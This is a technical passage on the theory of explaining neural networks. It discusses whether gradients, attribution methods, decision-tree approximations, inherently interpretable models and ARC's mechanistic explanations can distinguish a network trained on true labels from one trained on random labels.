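Zhang and colleagues trained networks of the same design on true labels and on random labels, so both networks belong to the same class of functions. The definition of an informative explanation refers to the class and to the network's prediction and explanation at one point, but not to the training labels. If a method is informative or uninformative for the whole class, that result therefore applies to both networks and can't be used to tell them apart. This is an inference from the definitions, not a theorem in the paper by Günther and colleagues.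 They deliberately judge classes instead of single functions because classes have proved easier to reason about in learning theory.

A user who knew the test accuracy could tell the two networks apart and narrow down the class of possible functions, but this would not be enough to make the gradient informative. The paper proves that gradients are fully uninformative even for functions that are very close to a linear function everywhere, because small ripples can still give them any slope at $x_0$. Knowing that a network classifies 86% of new pictures correctly restricts the function far less than knowing that it is nearly linear.

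Simple models can memorise random labels too. A linear model with 3,072 inputs, one for each number in a CIFAR-10 picture, can fit any labels for 3,000 pictures, as long as no picture is a linear combination of the others. Because the model is linear, its gradient and a single prediction determine its output for every possible picture. An explanation can therefore describe a model completely even when the model has learned nothing about what the pictures show.

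Separating the two networks requires a property measured on each trained network. The paper's one candidate is local stability, which means that the explanation changes only slowly within some radius of $x_0$. If the user receives the radius and the maximum rate of change along with the gradient, the gradient becomes informative even when the class has a limit on slope but none on curvature. For network A, which fits four coin flips, the gradient at (1, 1) is (6, 12) and stays constant within a distance of about 0.22. Anyone who knows this can calculate the output exactly throughout that disc.

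So a small network that has memorised coin-flip labels can have a stable gradient. In a large network, giving different labels to very similar pictures probably forces the gradient to change over much shorter distances, so the stable radius might be smaller than in the network trained on true labels. That would need testing, and the radius is hard to establish because checking the gradient at finitely many points can't prove that it is stable between them. Finitely many explanations can be uninformative for the same reason.

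Another candidate measures how well random labels can be predicted from a network's features. In *Learned Random Label Predictions as a Neural Network Complexity Metric* (2024), each training example gets a random label in addition to its real one. The network trains on the real labels, while an extra layer is trained to predict the random ones from the network's final features. The extra layer reached high accuracy, and kept improving after the network had almost finished fitting the real labels. Dropout, weight decay and label smoothing (training towards slightly less certain targets) all reduced this accuracy. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) also penalises the network when the extra layer predicts random labels confidently and correctly.

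A high score means the features identify individual examples, as a memorising network's features must. But the extra layer may do some of the memorising itself, as Hewitt and Liang's large probes did. If each picture has more features than there are training examples, a single layer can fit random labels from almost any features. It is also unknown whether a network with a high score has less stable gradients.

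### Which questions can an attribution answer?

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask whether a user can answer one particular question from an attribution, such as whether raising a feature slightly would raise the output. They treat this as a statistical test between two possibilities. Its sensitivity and specificity are the rates at which it correctly identifies each of them, in the worst case over all models in the class. A coin flip scores 0.5 on both. For any attribution method that is complete and linear, which includes SHAP and integrated gradients, they prove that

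$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \leq 1,$$

so that no way of reading the attribution guarantees a better result than guessing.

Completeness largely causes this problem. With a single feature and a baseline of 0, it requires the attribution at $x = 1$ to equal $f(1) - f(0)$. One model might rise steadily from 0 to 0.5. Another might rise from 0 to 0.7 at $x = 0.8$, then fall to 0.5 at $x = 1$. Both attributions are 0.5, but increasing $x$ a little raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. Linearity extends the problem to many features, because it requires a sum of one-feature functions to get the same attributions as those functions would get separately.

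The theorem assumes a model class that can combine any behaviour near $x$ with suitable straight pieces further away, as ReLU networks can. It also assumes a baseline that lies partly outside the neighbourhood of $x$. The plain gradient has no baseline, and it gives the correct answer for sufficiently small changes.

Worst cases may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. Take the models $f(x) = ax^2 - x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution, and a baseline distribution with mean 0 and mean square 0.6. At $x = 1$ the slope is positive if $a > 0.5$, but the attribution is positive only if $a > 2.5$, so the signs disagree for about 30% of these models. In the paper's general result, the rate for models of this type is between 25% and 50%, though the printed statement seems to omit the condition that the baseline has mean zero.

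They then trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every test, both at predicting the direction of a change and at finding features that the output is sensitive to. Gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. The image classifiers had learned from true labels and had test accuracies of 99%, 90% and 80%. If failing this test made a network unexplainable, ordinary accurate classifiers would be unexplainable too. However, the test is hard to pass on images because it changes one pixel at a time, which rarely affects the output much.

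By this standard, no model is unexplainable in itself. A question can be unanswerable with a given method for a given class of models, but a user can often answer it by running the model repeatedly on altered inputs. For ten pixels and a model with limited slope, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect a small sensitivity more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

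*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) objects that this theorem assumes complicated functions and offers users no clear way forward. It proves that attributions to single features can also fail for extremely simple functions with one group of correlated features. The product $x_1 x_2$ illustrates a similar difficulty. At (1, 1), setting either feature or both to zero lowers the output by 1. Each feature would therefore need a score of 1, but the two scores would also have to sum to 1. A single score of 1 for the pair does describe the effect of removing both. *Sum-of-Parts* therefore recommends attributions to groups. This also suggests that simplicity alone doesn't make a model explainable, because the form of explanation must suit the function.

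### Can a small tree replace the network?

A different approach is to look for a simple model that gives nearly the same answers. Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, ask when a small decision tree can do this for a classifier with two classes. The tree may use any question from a fixed list of simple ones, and its depth is the largest number of questions it asks about any input. A disc in the plane, with one class inside and the other outside, illustrates the three possible answers:

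- Not approximable: if every question is about the horizontal coordinate, no tree can tell a point inside the disc from one directly above it.
- Approximable but not interpretable: if the questions can use any straight line, some tree comes as close as required. But as the inputs crowd closer to the edge of the disc, the tree has to grow without limit.
- Uniformly interpretable: if no inputs fall in a narrow ring around the disc, a polygon that fits inside the ring separates the classes perfectly, and a tree of fixed depth can describe it.

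Surprisingly, if the depth needed can be bounded in terms of the required accuracy, then one constant depth is enough for every accuracy and every distribution of inputs, as long as the list of questions has a finite VC dimension. The proof combines weak trees. Suppose that, for every distribution, some tree of depth $d$ does better than a coin flip by a fixed margin. A theorem from game theory then implies that, for any finite set of inputs, there is a weighted mixture of such trees in which a clear majority of the weight votes for the right class on each input. A fixed number $r$ of trees drawn from the mixture preserves that majority. Attaching a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, and continuing this way through all $r$ trees, gives one tree of depth at most $r \times d$ that computes their majority vote.

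The constant can be large. If the vote needs 25 trees of depth 4, the combined tree may apply 100 tests to a single input, and few people would call such a tree interpretable.

This boundary doesn't separate the twin networks either, if the questions can use any flat cut through the input space. A ReLU network divides that space into finitely many regions with flat sides and is linear in each, so any two-class ReLU network is equivalent to some finite tree of such cuts. This, too, is an inference from the definitions. For example, Network A returns a positive output only when $x_1 + 2x_2$ lies between 0.5 and about 1.83 or between about 3.17 and 4.5. A tree of depth three reproduces its classes exactly, although the labels were coin flips.

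The tree's size could still differ between the two networks. By the counting argument, a tree that splits only on single pixel values would need at least about 2,200 leaves to reproduce typical random labels for 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, even with only two classes. True labels might need fewer leaves.

Bressan and colleagues prove that suitable trees exist, but not that they can be found efficiently. Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026) illustrate the practical work in *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*. They trained networks on people's preferences among recipes, queried the networks on sampled recipes, and fitted logical rules to the outputs. They first had to reduce the number of features to limit computing time. They judged the rules by how often they agreed with the network.

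### Models that are readable from the start

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls a model interpretable if its form is restricted before training, for example to a short list of rules, so that people can follow it. A black box is a model that is too complicated for people to follow or that a company keeps secret. For decisions about bail or medical treatment, Rudin would avoid black boxes rather than try to explain them afterwards.

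Rudin argues that post-hoc explanations "must be wrong", because a perfectly faithful explanation would equal the original model and make it unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and the user doesn't know which people those are. It can also agree with the model for the wrong reasons. For example, a model may predict rearrest from age and criminal record without using race, but race is correlated with both, so a fairly accurate explanation might still give race as the reason.

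The argument is weak against gradients because they aren't substitute models. Rudin also objects that saliency maps show which parts of an input a network uses but not how it uses them, and that objection does apply to gradients.

Rudin also denies that readable models have to be less accurate. COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to assess the risk of reoffending, draws on more than 130 factors. A machine-learned list of three rules about age, sex and previous offences was about as accurate. Most of this evidence comes from tabular data with meaningful features. Rudin concedes that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, where interpretability is also much harder to define, but thinks engineers can build some forms of interpretability into image classifiers without losing accuracy.

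One way to train a readable model is to minimise

$$\text{share of training examples misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{size of the model}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the training accuracy one would give up to make the model smaller by one rule. With $\lambda = 0.01$ and 50,000 examples, a rule has to correct more than 500 of them to be worth adding, so a rule that memorises a single label would be left out. The model would therefore fit random labels poorly, apart from a few chance patterns, and its low training accuracy would show that the labels were random. This follows from the formula, though Rudin doesn't present it as a test for random labels. Unlike the other boundaries, this one is sensitive to whether labels are true or random, but it requires training a new model, so it reveals something about the data rather than about an existing network.

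The approach has drawbacks, most of which Rudin acknowledges. There is no single definition of interpretability, finding the best small model is computationally hard, and companies can earn more from secret models. *Survey of Explainable Machine Learning with Visual and Granular Methods beyond Quasi-explanations* (Kovalerchuk, Ahmad and Teredesai, 2020) also argues that familiar simple models are not always interpretable. In a linear model that adds a length to a weight, changing the length from decimetres to metres can reverse which feature seems more important without changing the predictions. The survey calls a model explainable if an expert in the subject can understand it, and explained only if the expert also accepts it based on its accuracy and existing knowledge. By these definitions, a short decision tree that had memorised random diagnoses from blood pressure and age would be explainable,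 but no doctor should regard it as explained.

### Explanations that nobody can read

Rudin considers an explanation pointless if it is as complicated as the model. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to keep advanced AI systems safe, accepts such explanations. In ARC's *Competing with sampling*, an explanation is a formal description of a network's structure. It can be as long as the network and as incomprehensible to people, because it is meant for an algorithm, which uses it to estimate the network's average output.

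The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on random inputs. With $1/\varepsilon^2$ inputs, the expected squared error is $\varepsilon^2$ times the variance of the output. ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation, no longer than a constant multiple of the network's size, that lets an algorithm match or beat this error in about the same time. Knowing the network's structure can sometimes greatly reduce the number of runs needed. Suppose an output is dangerous only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would need about $10^{18}$ runs to see one dangerous output. Someone who knows the three conditions can estimate each probability separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results.

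By this standard, only parts of a network are unexplainable. ARC describes a circuit with 100 input bits, of which only the first ten matter, that happens to return 1 for 49% of the 1,024 combinations of those ten. The explanation should include the fact that the other 90 bits are irrelevant, but it shouldn't give a reason for the 49%, which is "unexplainable randomness". To find that figure, the algorithm has to check the combinations one by one. If it has time for only 512, it can assume that half of the rest return 1, and its expected squared error is then about a quarter of what 512 random samples would give.

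An explanation of a network that has memorised random labels could describe how the network looks up its labels and then list them. For CIFAR-10, the list would fit easily within the allowed length, since the random labels take up far fewer bits than the small Inception has weights. The network could then count as fully explained even though nobody had given a reason for any label. The twins might instead differ in how far the explanation beats sampling. ARC expects a large advantage for networks with much structure and little or none where the outputs are effectively random. If that is right, measuring the advantage could separate the twins, but this is again an inference.

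An explanation could meet this standard trivially by containing the average itself, so ARC requires the algorithm to answer a range of related questions, chosen at random after the explanation is fixed. ARC also requires the estimate to be "mechanistic", meaning deduced from the network's structure instead of inferred from samples, but has no formal definition of the word. An explanation may also exist but be impossible to find, so a stronger version of the conjecture is that a second algorithm could build it alongside training, in about the time that training takes.

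*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) provides some support, with a method that estimates the average output of wide multilayer perceptrons at initialisation much more efficiently than sampling does. The method can exploit the known distribution of the networks' random weights. Training changes that distribution in ways that depend on the data, so the result doesn't carry over to a network that has fitted either true or random labels.
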